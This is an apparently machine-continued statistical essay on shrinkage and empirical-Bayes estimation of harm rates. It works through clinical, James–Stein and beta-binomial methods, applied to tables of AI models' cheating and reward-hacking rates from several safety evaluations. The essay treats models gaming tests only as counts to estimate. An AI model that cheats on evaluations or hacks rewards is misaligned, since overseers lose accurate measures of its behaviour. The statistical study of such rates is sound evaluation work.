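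With 680 patients, the bootstrap factor brought the slope closer to 1 in 73% of datasets, but it still made some of the others worse. In most of those others, the slope was already close to 1 or above it before shrinkage, as in the ovarian tumour model. Pavlou and colleagues studied samples near the recommended size, so their results do not contradict the findings for 30 or 50 patients. They recommend Firth's correction instead of their own method when a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly, for example when one group has no events.

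Zero counts are common in tables of harm rates, and *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows that tuning can go badly wrong with them. The paper constructs two datasets, each with 100 observations in two groups. The first has 0 events in 20 observations and 9 in 80, and the second has 1 in 20 and 9 in 80. For the first dataset, cross-validation chose the smallest λ available, which amounts to no shrinkage, and the predicted risks were 0% and 11%. For the second it chose the largest, and the predicted risks were 10% in both groups, so one additional event switched the method from no shrinkage to almost full pooling. Firth's correction, with the intercept reset, gave stable predictions of 2% and 11% for the first dataset and 7% and 11% for the second.

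Šinkovec and colleagues saw the same pattern when they generated 500 such datasets. Tuning chose the smallest available λ in 42% of them and the largest in 38%. The researchers propose fixing the amount of shrinkage before seeing the data, based on what effects are plausible. An analyst who is 95% sure that a predictor multiplies or divides the odds by no more than four can express this as a normal prior with a variance of ½ on its coefficient. In their simulations, fixing the penalty in advance gave accurate coefficients and predictions, because the penalty did not depend on noise in the sample. The drawback is that someone has to choose and defend the prior.

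Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, question the use of a single penalty for all predictors. They split a health study of 21,570 people into small subsets and used the full study as a stand-in for the truth. They predicted blood pressure from 17 variables, five of which were pure noise. One version of ridge regression used one penalty for age, sex and body mass index, which earlier studies had linked to blood pressure, and another for the remaining variables. In subsets of 100 people, this reduced the mean squared error by 16% compared with a single penalty. With 50 people, it was as accurate as single-penalty ridge regression with about 85, or unpenalised regression with about 135. Assigning the variables to the two groups at random did no harm on average, because the method estimates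 both penalties from the data.

A single penalty also shrank the coefficient of body mass index too much, because it penalized this strong predictor as heavily as the weak ones needed. Van de Wiel and colleagues avoid this with local shrinkage, a Bayesian method that gives each coefficient its own penalty and shrinks strong predictors much less. They tested it in logistic models with 100 patients and ten events per variable. It calibrated and predicted better than Firth's correction when the effects were weak, and about as well when they were moderate or strong. The test used only 50 training sets and did not include the uniform factors, so it does not show whether local shrinkage would beat the bootstrap factor.

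A uniform factor pulls every patient's predicted risk towards the average, just as it shrinks every predictor's coefficient, even when that patient's risk really is exceptional. Vach (2001), in *Cross Validation Calibration Based Shrinkage*, found in simulations of a related factor that predictions improved on average but became distinctly worse for some patients. Vach argues that statisticians need to reconsider the loss function, the rule that sets how much each error counts, before anyone recommends shrinkage for medical use.

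## Empirical-Bayes shrinkage of several rates at once

Unlike Vach's warning about individual patients, the best-known mathematical argument for shrinkage concerns total error. In the 1950s, statisticians found that when several averages are estimated at once, pulling the estimates toward a common value can lower the expected total error. Empirical Bayes, which developed alongside this result, treats the true rates as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution from the table itself.

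### The James–Stein result

Suppose each of k groups has a true value θᵢ and an observed value Xᵢ, and the observation errors are independent and normal with the same known variance V. The score for a set of estimates is the total squared error, the sum over the groups of (estimate − θᵢ)². If the estimates are the observed values, the expected total is kV.

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, proved that with three or more groups another method has a lower expected total whatever the true values are. With one or two groups, no method beats the observed values everywhere. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, published an explicit formula:

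estimate = μ + [1 − (k − 2)V/S] (Xᵢ − μ), where S = Σ(Xᵢ − μ)².

Here μ is a target that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. If every true value equals the target, the expected total error is 2V instead of kV. The expected error rises toward kV, without reaching it, as the true values move away from the target.

The formula works because the observed values are, on average, more spread out than the true values. The expected value of S is Σ(θᵢ − μ)² + kV, so chance adds kV to the real spread. We can use several observed values together to estimate how much of their distance from the target is due to chance, but we can't do this with only one.

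The result holds even when the groups are unrelated, which is why it is known as a paradox. But the true values of unrelated groups usually lie far from any common target, so the formula barely changes the estimates and does little to reduce their error.

James and Stein also relaxed some of the assumptions, starting with the case where the analyst has to estimate V from separate data. Because several people had feared that the result depended on a penalty that grows without limit as errors grow, they showed that some shrinkage is still better than none under penalties that level off. They stated a similar result for errors that are not normal, but they had no formula they could seriously recommend for either of these last two cases.

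In practice the analyst rarely has a target in advance and uses the average of the observed values, X̄. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, credit this idea to Dennis Lindley. Estimating the target uses up one more piece of information, so k − 3 replaces k − 2 and the method needs at least four groups:

estimate = X̄ + [1 − (k − 3)V/S] (Xᵢ − X̄), with S now measured from X̄.

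If S is very small, the bracket becomes negative and the formula pushes high values below the average. Setting a negative bracket to zero avoids this and lowers the expected total error further.

The James–Stein guarantee assumes that variance doesn't depend on the true rate, but harm rates come from binomial counts, whose variance does. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (Nguyen, Pal and Dang, 2026) cites a 1971 result by Johnson that no shrinkage method beats the raw rates for every possible set of binomial rates. This is plausible because if three models have true harm rates of 0%, 0% and 100%, their raw rates are always exactly right, and any method that moves them adds error. The guarantee therefore holds only approximately for harm rates, and only when the counts are large enough for the normal approximation to work.

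### Eighteen batting averages

The standard illustration of the method uses baseball batting averages. A batting average is a raw rate, the share of a player's official at-bats that end in a hit. Efron and Morris took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted their averages for the rest of the season.

They first converted each average y to √45 × arcsin(2y − 1). On this scale the sampling variance is close to 1 whatever the player's true average, as the theorem requires. S was about 19, barely more than the 17 expected by chance if all 18 players had the same true average. The formula therefore kept only 21% of each player's distance from the group average.

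| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| Scott | .222 | .254 | .303 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

On the converted scale, the total squared error fell by 71%, from 17.56 to 5.01. John Tukey had told a statistics meeting in 1972 that such reductions would not exceed 10% in practical situations. In terms of batting averages, the typical (root mean square) error fell from .065 to .035.

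The shrunken estimate was closer to the later average for 15 of the 18 players. Two of the exceptions, Swoboda and Rodriguez, happened to start the season near their later averages. The third was Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter whom Efron and Morris included to test the method on an extreme case. His raw average was 54 thousandths too high and his shrunken estimate 56 thousandths too low. Shrinkage hardly changed the size of the error but reversed its direction. The same reversal in a harm rate would matter a good deal, because the estimate would understate the harm.

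The theorem covers only the total error. For a single group, the expected squared error can rise to about k/4 times that of the raw value. Efron and Morris therefore also tried a version that limits how far any estimate can move from its raw value. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's estimate became .351, and in theory the method kept 80% of its reduction in expected total error. On these data the total error rose to about 5.8, still a third of the raw values' total error.

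The baseball data suit the method unusually well. All 18 players had 45 at-bats and did the same job. Their later averages ranged only from .200 to .346, while an average over that many at-bats has a standard error of about .066.

### The weight in the normal model

The empirical-Bayes version starts from the true harm rates themselves. Suppose they vary from model to model with mean μ and variance τ², the between-model variance, and that each raw rate has sampling variance V. An estimate that keeps a share s of the raw rate's distance from μ faces the same trade-off as a clinical shrinkage factor, between shrinking real differences and keeping chance error. Its expected squared error is

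(1 − s)²τ² + s²V.

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

s = τ²/(τ² + V).

This derivation does not require normal distributions. If the true rates and the errors are both normal, the estimate is also the posterior mean, and the posterior variance is sV.

For example, suppose that harm rates average 10% and have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across models. With 20 tests per model, V is 45 squared points and s is 25/(25 + 45), or 0.36. With 475 tests, V falls to 1.9 and s rises to 0.93.

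Empirical Bayes estimates μ and τ² from the table, whereas a fully Bayesian analyst would set them before the tests. Efron and Morris show that one way of estimating them gives the James–Stein estimator. Under the normal model, the observed values have variance τ² + V around μ, and the expected value of (k − 2)/S is exactly 1/(τ² + V). Replacing 1/(τ² + V) with (k − 2)/S in the weight 1 − V/(τ² + V) gives the James–Stein factor, 1 − (k − 2)V/S.

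The same calculation shows how much of the benefit of shrinkage is lost when the distribution has to be estimated. With a fixed target, the James–Stein formula achieves on average (k − 2)/k of the reduction in squared error that would be possible if τ² were known. When μ is also estimated from the data, the share is (k − 3)/k, which is 83% for 18 baseball players but only 40% for five AI models.

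Researchers already use this weight in AI work to correct for differences between human raters. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) studied 1,394 people who had scored chatbot responses from 0 to 100, each using the scale differently. A reward model predicts such scores, so its predictions need a correction for each person. The typical error was 25.52 points with one correction shared by everybody, 23.73 with separate corrections, and 23.33 with separate corrections shrunk toward the average. Shrinkage beat the unshrunk corrections for 77% of raters, but it lowered their typical error by less than 2%. Raj also had over a thousand raters from whom to estimate τ², while a table of safety results may cover only five models.

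### The beta-binomial estimate

The normal model treats a raw rate as a measurement with a known error. The beta-binomial model works with the counts directly. It assumes that true harm rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which has mean m = a/(a + b). After x harmful outcomes in n tests, the distribution for that model's rate is Beta(x + a, n − x + b), with mean

(x + a)/(n + a + b).

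The prior acts like a + b extra tests, a of them harmful. Two estimates from earlier are special cases. Setting a = b = 1 gives the uniform prior used for the Bayesian intervals for small counts, and setting a = b = ½ gives Firth's correction for a single rate. Both add a small, fixed number of imaginary tests with a harm rate of 50%, whereas empirical Bayes estimates the number and the rate from the other models' results.

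The formula can be rewritten as a weighted average,

s × (x/n) + (1 − s) × m, with s = n/(n + a + b).

The weight n/(n + a + b) equals the normal model's weight, τ²/(τ² + V). The beta distribution has variance τ² = m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1), and the sampling variance averaged over that distribution is V = m(1 − m)(a + b)/[n(a + b + 1)]. The ratio V/τ² is therefore (a + b)/n, which makes the two weights equal.

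The parameters a and b have to be estimated from data on several models. Nguyen and colleagues tried to estimate them from one count by maximum likelihood and proved that no finite solution exists. The likelihood keeps rising as the prior concentrates on the raw rate x/n, so in the limit the method returns that rate unchanged. Matching the mean and variance also failed, because one count cannot determine two parameters.

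### The link to the clinical shrinkage factor

When every model has the same number of tests, the empirical-Bayes weight and the clinical shrinkage factor have the same formula. Let rᵢ be the raw rates and r̄ their average, and let V = r̄(1 − r̄)/n. The usual chi-square statistic for differences between the models is

χ² = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²/V, with df = k − 1.

The sample variance of the raw rates is Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²/(k − 1), which equals χ²V/df. It estimates τ² + V, because the raw rates contain both real differences and chance. Subtracting V leaves an estimate of τ², and dividing that by the whole gives

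s = (χ² − df)/χ².

Van Houwelingen and le Cessie's factor is the same expression but uses the likelihood-ratio chi-square, which is usually close to the chi-square used here. The derivations also match, with the total signal Q in place of τ² and the total noise kσ² in place of V.

In this notation the James–Stein factor is 1 − (df − 2)/χ², so it always shrinks less than the clinical factor, 1 − df/χ². For the baseball players, the clinical formula would have kept 10% of each distance instead of 21%. The James–Stein factor subtracts 2 from df because the average of 1/χ² is larger than 1 divided by the average of χ². When the data are normal, this correction is exact.

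This small difference matters in a table of five models. James and Stein calculated the error for a factor of the form 1 − c/χ² with any constant c. Applied to shrinkage toward the average, their result implies that the expected total error is lowest at c = df − 2 and is below that of the raw rates only if c is between zero and 2(df − 2). With five models, df is 4, so the clinical formula's c = 4 equals the upper limit. If the analyst lets the factor go negative, the formula then has the same expected total error as the raw rates, whatever the true rates are. With six or more models, its expected total error is lower than that of the raw rates.

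Setting negative factors to zero makes the clinical formula usable for five models. If all five true rates are equal, this reduces the formula's expected total error from 5V to about 1.5V, compared with about 2.5V for the James–Stein factor under the same rule. The clinical factor is better when the models' true rates are similar, and James–Stein is safer when they differ.

A clinical shrinkage factor moves predictions on the log-odds scale toward a value set by the intercept. Empirical Bayes instead moves estimates toward the mean of the assumed distribution, which the analyst can let vary with known features of each model. It can work on the probability, log-odds or arcsine scale.

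### The five-model cheating table

The AISI results, with 475 runs for each of five models, are simple enough to work through by hand. The cheating counts, in the order of the earlier table, are 67, 60, 54, 43 and 37. *最新安全评估报告* ("Latest safety evaluation report"; 茄子, 2026) gives the same figures for the first three.

The calculation below treats all runs as independent:

1. The models cheated in 261 of 2,375 runs, so r̄ is 10.99%.
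2. The sampling variance V is 0.1099 × 0.8901/475, which gives a standard error of 1.44 percentage points.
3. The expected count is 52.2 per model. The deviations from it are 14.8, 7.8, 1.8, −9.2 and −15.2, and their squares add up to 598.8.
4. Dividing 598.8 by 475² and then by V gives χ² = 12.89 on 4 degrees of freedom.
5. The empirical-Bayes weight is (12.89 − 4)/12.89 = 0.69. The James–Stein factor toward the average is 1 − 2/12.89 = 0.84.

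| Model | Raw rate | Empirical Bayes (s = 0.69) | James–Stein (s = 0.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 13.1% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

The raw rates have a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Removing the sampling variance leaves an estimated between-model standard deviation of 2.1 points. If the five true rates were equal, a χ² of 12.89 or more would occur about 1.2% of the time, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the differences.

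The changes are small. GPT-5.4's rate falls by one point, less than its standard error of 1.6 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates narrows from 6.3 points to 4.4. The order of the models stays the same because they all have the same number of runs.

If the true rates are as spread out as estimated, the James–Stein factor lowers the expected total squared error by about 9%. This is much closer to Tukey's ten percent than to the baseball result, because 475 runs leave little error to remove and five models are too few to estimate well how much to shrink the rates.

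A clinical statistician would fit a logistic regression to the table, with four indicator variables for the models. The likelihood-ratio χ² is 13.1, and the shrinkage factor is again 0.69. Applying this factor to the log-odds and resetting the intercept moves GPT-5.4 to 13.1% and Mythos Preview to 8.7%. The results on the two scales nearly agree because all five rates lie between 7% and 15%, where log-odds are almost linear in probability.

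In beta-binomial terms, a weight of 0.69 with 475 runs corresponds to a = 23.5 and a + b of about 214, so the prior built from the table counts as much as about 214 runs of the model itself. The estimate for GPT-5.4 is then (67 + 23.5)/(475 + 214), or 13.1%.

All these figures depend on the runs being independent. If repeated runs of the same tasks produced a design effect of 3, as in the earlier guess about the task suite, χ² would fall to 4.3, the empirical-Bayes weight would fall to 0.07, and GPT-5.4's estimate would be 11.2%, almost the average. This probably overstates the change if all five models faced the same tasks. But the assumption about repeated runs still affects GPT-5.4's estimate far more than the choice between 0.69 and 0.84.

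### Unequal numbers of tests

Safety tables often include models with very different numbers of tests, because a new model may get only a short trial while an older one has been tested hundreds of times. Empirical Bayes adjusts for this automatically because V, and therefore the weight, differs between models, whereas a uniform factor shrinks every model's rate by the same proportion.

Suppose a sixth model joins the cheating table with a raw rate of 20%, and the prior stays at 214 imaginary runs averaging 11.0%.

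| Runs | Cheating runs | Weight on the raw rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.09 | 11.8% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.32 | 13.9% |
| 475 | 95 | 0.69 | 17.2% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 0.90 | 19.1% |

A uniform factor of 0.69 would give 17.2% in every row. That trusts 20 runs too much and 2,000 runs too little.

Shrinking rates by different amounts can also change their ranking. Efron and Morris analysed blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. For each city they compared the number of infections with the number expected from the ages of the people tested. The highest city was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points, and the next was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. After shrinkage, the first city's excess fell to 3.5% and its rank to twelfth, while the second city's excess fell only to 19%.

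The simple χ² formula doesn't give the shrinkage weights when sampling variances differ between cities. Each city's squared deviation minus its sampling variance is a rough estimate of τ². Efron and Morris averaged these estimates, giving more weight to cities with more precise rates. Those weights depend on τ², so the calculation must be repeated until the estimate stops changing.

The reordering is sensible if the aim is a low total error. In a safety table, however, a model with a high harm rate on a few tests can receive a lower estimate than a model with a moderate rate on many. A reader who sees only the shrunken estimates cannot tell whether the lower one reflects good behaviour or a lack of tests.

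### Rates near zero

The choice of scale hardly mattered in the cheating table, but it matters much more in Gray Swan's reward-hacking results, which range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The illustration here uses the rates listed earlier for nine of the 20 models. These rates average 18.3%.

Even light shrinkage can greatly change a low rate. On the probability scale, a factor of 0.95 roughly doubles GPT-6.2 Astra's estimated rate, from 0.8% to 1.7%. Over 10,000 agent runs, this raises the expected number of cheating runs from 80 to 167. Total squared error barely reflects the doubling, because a change of 0.9 percentage points counts for less than one squared point, while moving Gemini 3.8 Flash from 62.8% to 60.6% counts for about five.

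Shrinking on the log-odds scale affects low and high rates more evenly. The average log-odds of the same nine rates corresponds to a rate of 9.0%, and a factor of 0.95 moves GPT-6.2 Astra only to 0.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash down to 59.4%. Shrinkage on this scale multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points, so slight shrinkage does not double a low rate.

However, the right factor also depends on the scale. The sampling variance of a log-odds is roughly 1/[np(1 − p)], which is large when harmful outcomes are rare. If each score is equivalent to 140 independent runs, the figure guessed earlier from Gray Swan's interval for Opus 5.5, this variance is about 0.90 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.03 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimated between-model variance is about 3.1, so the weights on the two models' own log-odds are 0.78 and 0.99.

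| Method | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| Factor of 0.95 on probabilities | 1.7% | 60.6% |
| Factor of 0.95 on log-odds | 0.9% | 59.4% |
| Normal model on log-odds, separate weights | 1.4% | 62.2% |
| Beta-binomial | 1.0% | 62.2% |

The last two methods agree on the highest rate but differ by two fifths on the lowest. A score of 0.8% on 140 runs is about one harmful outcome, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. The normal model on log-odds assumes that very low rates are rare, whereas the fitted beta distribution, with a = 0.35 and b = 1.56, has a tall peak at zero.

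The arcsine scale that Efron and Morris used lies between the other two. They checked that, with 45 at-bats, its sampling variance was nearly constant for true batting averages between .15 and .85. That range includes every baseball player, but most of the better-behaved AI models have harm rates below .15.

A count of zero is harder still to handle because its log-odds is minus infinity. An analyst has to add a fraction of an event first or fit a model to the counts. The beta-binomial formula works without this adjustment, but its estimate then comes almost entirely from the prior. For a model with no harmful outcomes in 20 tests, the prior from the cheating table, which carries the weight of 214 tests, gives an estimate of 10.0%. The prior from the nine reward-hacking rates, which carries the weight of about two tests, gives 1.6%.

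## Estimating the amount of shrinkage from a few models

The priors in these calculations came from tables of five and nine models. The shrinkage factor depends on the between-model variance, which is hard to estimate precisely from so few rates. The normal model shows how imprecise the estimate is.

### How well five models determine the factor

Suppose that every model has the same sampling variance V and that the between-model variance τ² equals V, so that the right factor is 0.5. The raw rates then have variance 2V, and the statistic χ² = Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²/V behaves like 2X, where X follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The moment estimate from the previous section, (χ² − df)/χ², becomes

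estimated s = 1 − df/(2X).

With five models this factor is 1 − 2/X. The analyst sets negative values to zero, so the estimate is zero whenever X is 2 or less, which happens with probability 1 − 2/e, or 26%. In one table out of ten, X exceeds 7.78, which gives a factor of 0.74 or more.

| Models | 10th percentile of estimated s | Median | 90th percentile | Tables with s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
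| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 26% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 12% |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.1% |

When the factor is zero, every model receives the same rate. If models' true rates vary as much as the sampling error does, a quarter of five-model tables would therefore show no differences between the models. *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* (Morris and Tang, 2011) gives a general formula for the chance that the estimated factor is zero. Adapted to shrinkage toward the average, it is the probability that a chi-square variable with df degrees of freedom is at most df × (1 − s). For five models, this probability is 9% if the right factor, s, is 0.75 and 44% if it is 0.25.

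Running more tests per model makes 1 − s smaller, so errors in estimating it matter less, but the relative error doesn't get smaller. Before truncation, the estimate of 1 − s equals the true value times df/X, and the distribution of that multiplier depends only on the number of models. With five models, the multiplier lies between 0.51 and 3.8 in 80% of tables.

The same reasoning gives a confidence interval for the factor s in the AISI cheating table. If the runs are independent, χ² × (1 − s) follows a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. With χ² = 12.89, the estimate of s is 0.69 and its 95% interval runs from 0.14 to 0.96, so the table barely determines s. Across that interval, GPT-5.4's shrunken rate ranges from 11.4% to 14.0%.

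*Every Model Cheats* (2026) has a larger table, with 22 models tested on the same 23 offensive cyber tasks. Under the baseline prompt, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks on average. At that rate, one model's measured rate has a standard error of 9.8 percentage points. If the models' true rates also had a standard deviation of 9.8 points, the estimated factor would fall between 0.21 and 0.65 in 80% of such tables, so it is still quite uncertain even with 22 models.

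Shrinkage can still reduce error when the factor is badly estimated. In the five-model case with s = 0.5, the expected total squared error is 5V for the raw rates, about 3.5V with the truncated moment estimate, and 3V with the true factor. The moment estimate therefore achieves about three quarters of the possible reduction on average, but in a quarter of tables it assigns all five models the same rate even though their true rates differ.

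### When chance widens the table

In clinical simulations by Van Calster and colleagues, the datasets that needed the most shrinkage tended to get the least. The example below shows the same pattern for harm rates. Five models have true rates of 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, and each takes 90 tests, which makes the sampling variance about equal to the variance of the true rates. Each of the two columns gives a set of counts that these models could plausibly produce. The ideal factor minimises the total squared error for that set.

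| | Wide table | Narrow table |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcomes out of 90 | 3, 10, 5, 11, 16 | 7, 9, 8, 11, 10 |
| χ² on 4 degrees of freedom | 13.1 | 1.2 |
| Ideal factor | 0.46 | 1.44 |
| Factor from the formula | 0.69 | 0 |
| Squared error of the raw rates | 51 | 17 |
| Squared error after the formula | 20 | 40 |
| Squared error with a constant 0.5 | 13 | 25 |

The errors are totals over the five models, in squared percentage points. In the wide table, the raw rates happen to be more spread out than the true rates, so the formula shrinks them too little, though it still reduces the error. In the narrow table, the raw rates happen to be much closer together than the true rates. They should be spread apart, but the formula merges them and more than doubles the error.

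The analogy with the clinical results is limited because the true effects never changed within each of those simulated scenarios, so every difference in χ² came from luck. If each table instead contains new models, with true rates drawn from the same normal distribution, then each model's expected true deviation, given the raw rates, is exactly half its raw deviation, however spread out the raw rates are. The ideal factor still averages 0.5 at every value of χ², and the negative correlation disappears, but the formula's variation remains useless because it doesn't follow the ideal factor.

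A large χ² is informative only when evaluations differ in how much their models really vary. The formula has an advantage over a constant factor because it can easily distinguish Gray Swan's widely spread reward-hacking table from a table of nearly identical models. But an intermediate χ², such as 6 or 8 on 4 degrees of freedom, could come from either kind of evaluation.

### Repeated runs and shared tasks

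The factor also depends on V, and repeated runs of the same task make V larger than the binomial formula gives. In the cheating table, assuming a design effect of 2 halves χ² to 6.4, which lowers the estimated factor from 0.69 to 0.38 and GPT-5.4's estimate from 13.1% to 12.2%.

The full design effect is too large a correction if all five models faced the same tasks. A task with an obvious loophole raises every model's rate and the average together, so the deviations from the average don't change. A loophole that only one model tends to find does change them.

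Let ρ₁ be the share of a single run's variance that comes from task effects common to all models, and ρ₂ the share from effects specific to one model on one task. With m runs per task, the design effect for a single model's rate is 1 + (m − 1)(ρ₁ + ρ₂). For deviations from the average it is only

1 − ρ₁ + (m − 1)ρ₂.

The table applies this to five runs per task and a total correlation of 0.25, which gives the design effect of 2 for a single rate.

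| Source of the correlation | Design effect for comparisons | Estimated s | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All common to the models | 0.75 | 0.77 | 13.4% |
| Half common, half specific | 1.375 | 0.57 | 12.8% |
| All specific to one model | 2 | 0.38 | 12.2% |

If the task effects are entirely common to all models, the right correction weakens the shrinkage. AISI found that the kinds of cheating varied widely across models, so at least some of the correlation is probably specific to individual models. Results for each model on each task would show whether this is so.

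Researchers with such data can estimate task and model effects together. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) ran eight models five times on each of nine flawed programming problems under every test condition. Its regression has a random intercept for each model and each problem, which treats both as draws from wider populations. The problem intercepts account for effects that a problem has on all models, but not for one model's weakness on one problem.

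Even a perfect correction doesn't remove error that comes from the choice of tasks. If the tasks happen to be unusually easy to cheat on, all the rates are too high, and so is the average toward which they shrink.

### A prior on the between-model variance

The estimate of τ² can collapse to zero because the likelihood can be highest there even when much larger values fit almost as well. A Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values instead of choosing the best-fitting one. It needs a prior for τ² or τ, and with five models the choice of prior matters.

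With a prior that is flat in τ² and five models of equal precision, the posterior density of 1 − s is proportional to exp[−(1 − s)χ²/2] between 0 and 1. The posterior mean of s is therefore at least 0.5, however alike the raw rates are. Morris and Tang prefer this prior because its estimates perform well in repeated sampling. A prior that is flat in τ gives more weight to small values of τ, so it produces more shrinkage.

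| Method | s with independent runs | GPT-5.4 | s with a design effect of 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment formula | 0.69 | 13.1% | 0.38 | 12.2% |
| James–Stein | 0.84 | 13.6% | 0.69 | 13.1% |
| Prior flat in τ | 0.73 | 13.3% | 0.51 | 12.6% |
| Prior flat in τ² | 0.85 | 13.6% | 0.73 | 13.3% |

In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) suggests a flat prior on τ in general, and a half-t prior when there are few groups. A half-t distribution is the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, so it discourages implausibly large values without excluding them. Gelman also shows that inverse-gamma priors, once a common choice for analysts who wanted to assume nothing, cause serious problems. Morris and Tang describe the extreme case, a prior proportional to 1/τ², which puts essentially all its weight next to zero and forces complete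 pooling whatever the data are.

Analysts who want a single estimate of the variance can keep it above zero with less computation. Morris and Tang multiply the likelihood by τ² before maximising it. The product is zero at τ² = 0, so its maximum must be above zero. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, recommends a gamma prior for the same purpose. *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis* describes a version in which the estimate of τ is one standard error above zero whenever maximum likelihood would give zero.

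These methods prevent the collapse, but they can't supply information that the table lacks. If a model is no worse than the others but had a high observed harm rate by chance, its estimate will stay higher under a flat prior than under the moment formula. The choice of prior matters most when there are few models and harms are rare, as is often the case in safety evaluations. Pateras, Nikolakopoulos and Roes (2020), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in a sparse‐event meta‐analysis*, note that Bayesian results are known to be sensitive to this choice when trials are few and events are rare.

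### Evidence from earlier evaluations

Earlier evaluations could provide a better prior, as earlier trials have in medicine. *Meta-analysis with a single study* (van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman, 2025) used 1,635 meta-analyses, each combining at least five trials of a treatment, to estimate how much true effects vary between trials (τ). In standardised units, the median τ was 0.16, and the middle half of the values ran from 0.09 to 0.30.

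With priors on both the average effect and its variation, they could shrink the result of a single trial. In simulated data built to resemble the originals, the typical error in estimating the trial's own effect fell from 0.38 to 0.29, and the 95% intervals kept their coverage. But most of that gain came from knowing the usual size of treatment effects. The evidence about τ is much less precise. If a trial's standard error is also 0.16, values of τ from 0.09 to 0.30 imply factors from 0.24 to 0.78. Even with more than 18,000 trials, s for a new treatment is therefore about as uncertain as it is with a five-model table, although combining the two sources would give a better estimate than either alone.

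*Implementing informative priors for heterogeneity in meta‐analysis using meta‐regression and pseudo data* gives a way to judge how strong such a prior is. An inverse-gamma prior with shape parameter α acts like 2α extra studies whose effects are known almost exactly. Applied to a safety table of five models, a prior with α = 2 would act like four extra models measured almost exactly, while the five real ones are measured with error.

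The earlier evidence also has to fit the new evaluation. In *Every Model Cheats*, the average share of tasks with a cheating attempt fell from 33.0% under the baseline prompt to 18.6% and 8.5% under two prompts meant to discourage cheating. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, derive the best weight for an old result:

w = V/(d² + V + V₀),

where V is the sampling variance of the new estimate, V₀ that of the old one, and d the difference between the true values they measure. Suppose a new model has a true rate of 8.5% under the strictest prompt and takes the same 23 tasks. If an evaluator combines its raw rate with the old baseline average of 33.0%, the best weight on the old figure is about 5%. Equal weights would make the expected squared error nearly five times that of the raw rate alone.

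In practice, nobody knows d. Zhang and colleagues propose a gate that allows borrowing from past experiments only when a statistical test indicates that the difference is small. Such a test has little power when the new evaluation is small, so the gate will often exclude evidence that would have helped.

The choice of models can also distort a prior. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* screened 14 models and kept only the eight that hacked at least 8% of the time for its main experiment. That was sensible for testing a remedy, but a prior built from those eight would put too little weight on models that rarely hack.

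Even a suitable prior may not help a model whose true rate is far from the prior's centre. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, give the exact condition for a normal prior with standard deviation τ. The prior lowers the expected squared error at every sample size if its centre is within √2 × τ of the true value. If the centre is further away, the prior helps only up to a certain number of observations. The cheating table gives a prior centred on 11.0% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so it helps at every sample size when a model's true rate is within 3 points of the centre. For a model with a true rate of 20%, it helps only up to about 22 runs.

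Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, treat the strength of pooling as the researcher's choice rather than as a fact about a population to be estimated. Their theory assumes a small, fixed number of groups. They recommend showing how the results change over a range of pooling strengths. For GPT-5.4, the estimated harm rate ranges from 11.0% with full pooling to 14.1% with none.

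### A fixed correction for one rate

Firth's correction is a small, fixed adjustment that requires no data from other models and no variance estimate. For x harmful results in n tests, it estimates the rate as (x + ½)/(n + 1). This is a weighted average of the raw rate and 50%, with a weight of n/(n + 1) on the raw rate. That weight is 0.95 with 20 tests, and with 475 tests the correction is negligible.

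Pulling estimates toward one half works poorly for rare harms. With 20 tests, a model with a true rate of 1% receives an average estimate of 3.3%, and no estimate can be below 2.4%. The correction lowers the expected squared error only when the true rate is between about 9% and 91%. Below 9%, where many safety results fall, the added bias increases the error by more than the lower variance reduces it.

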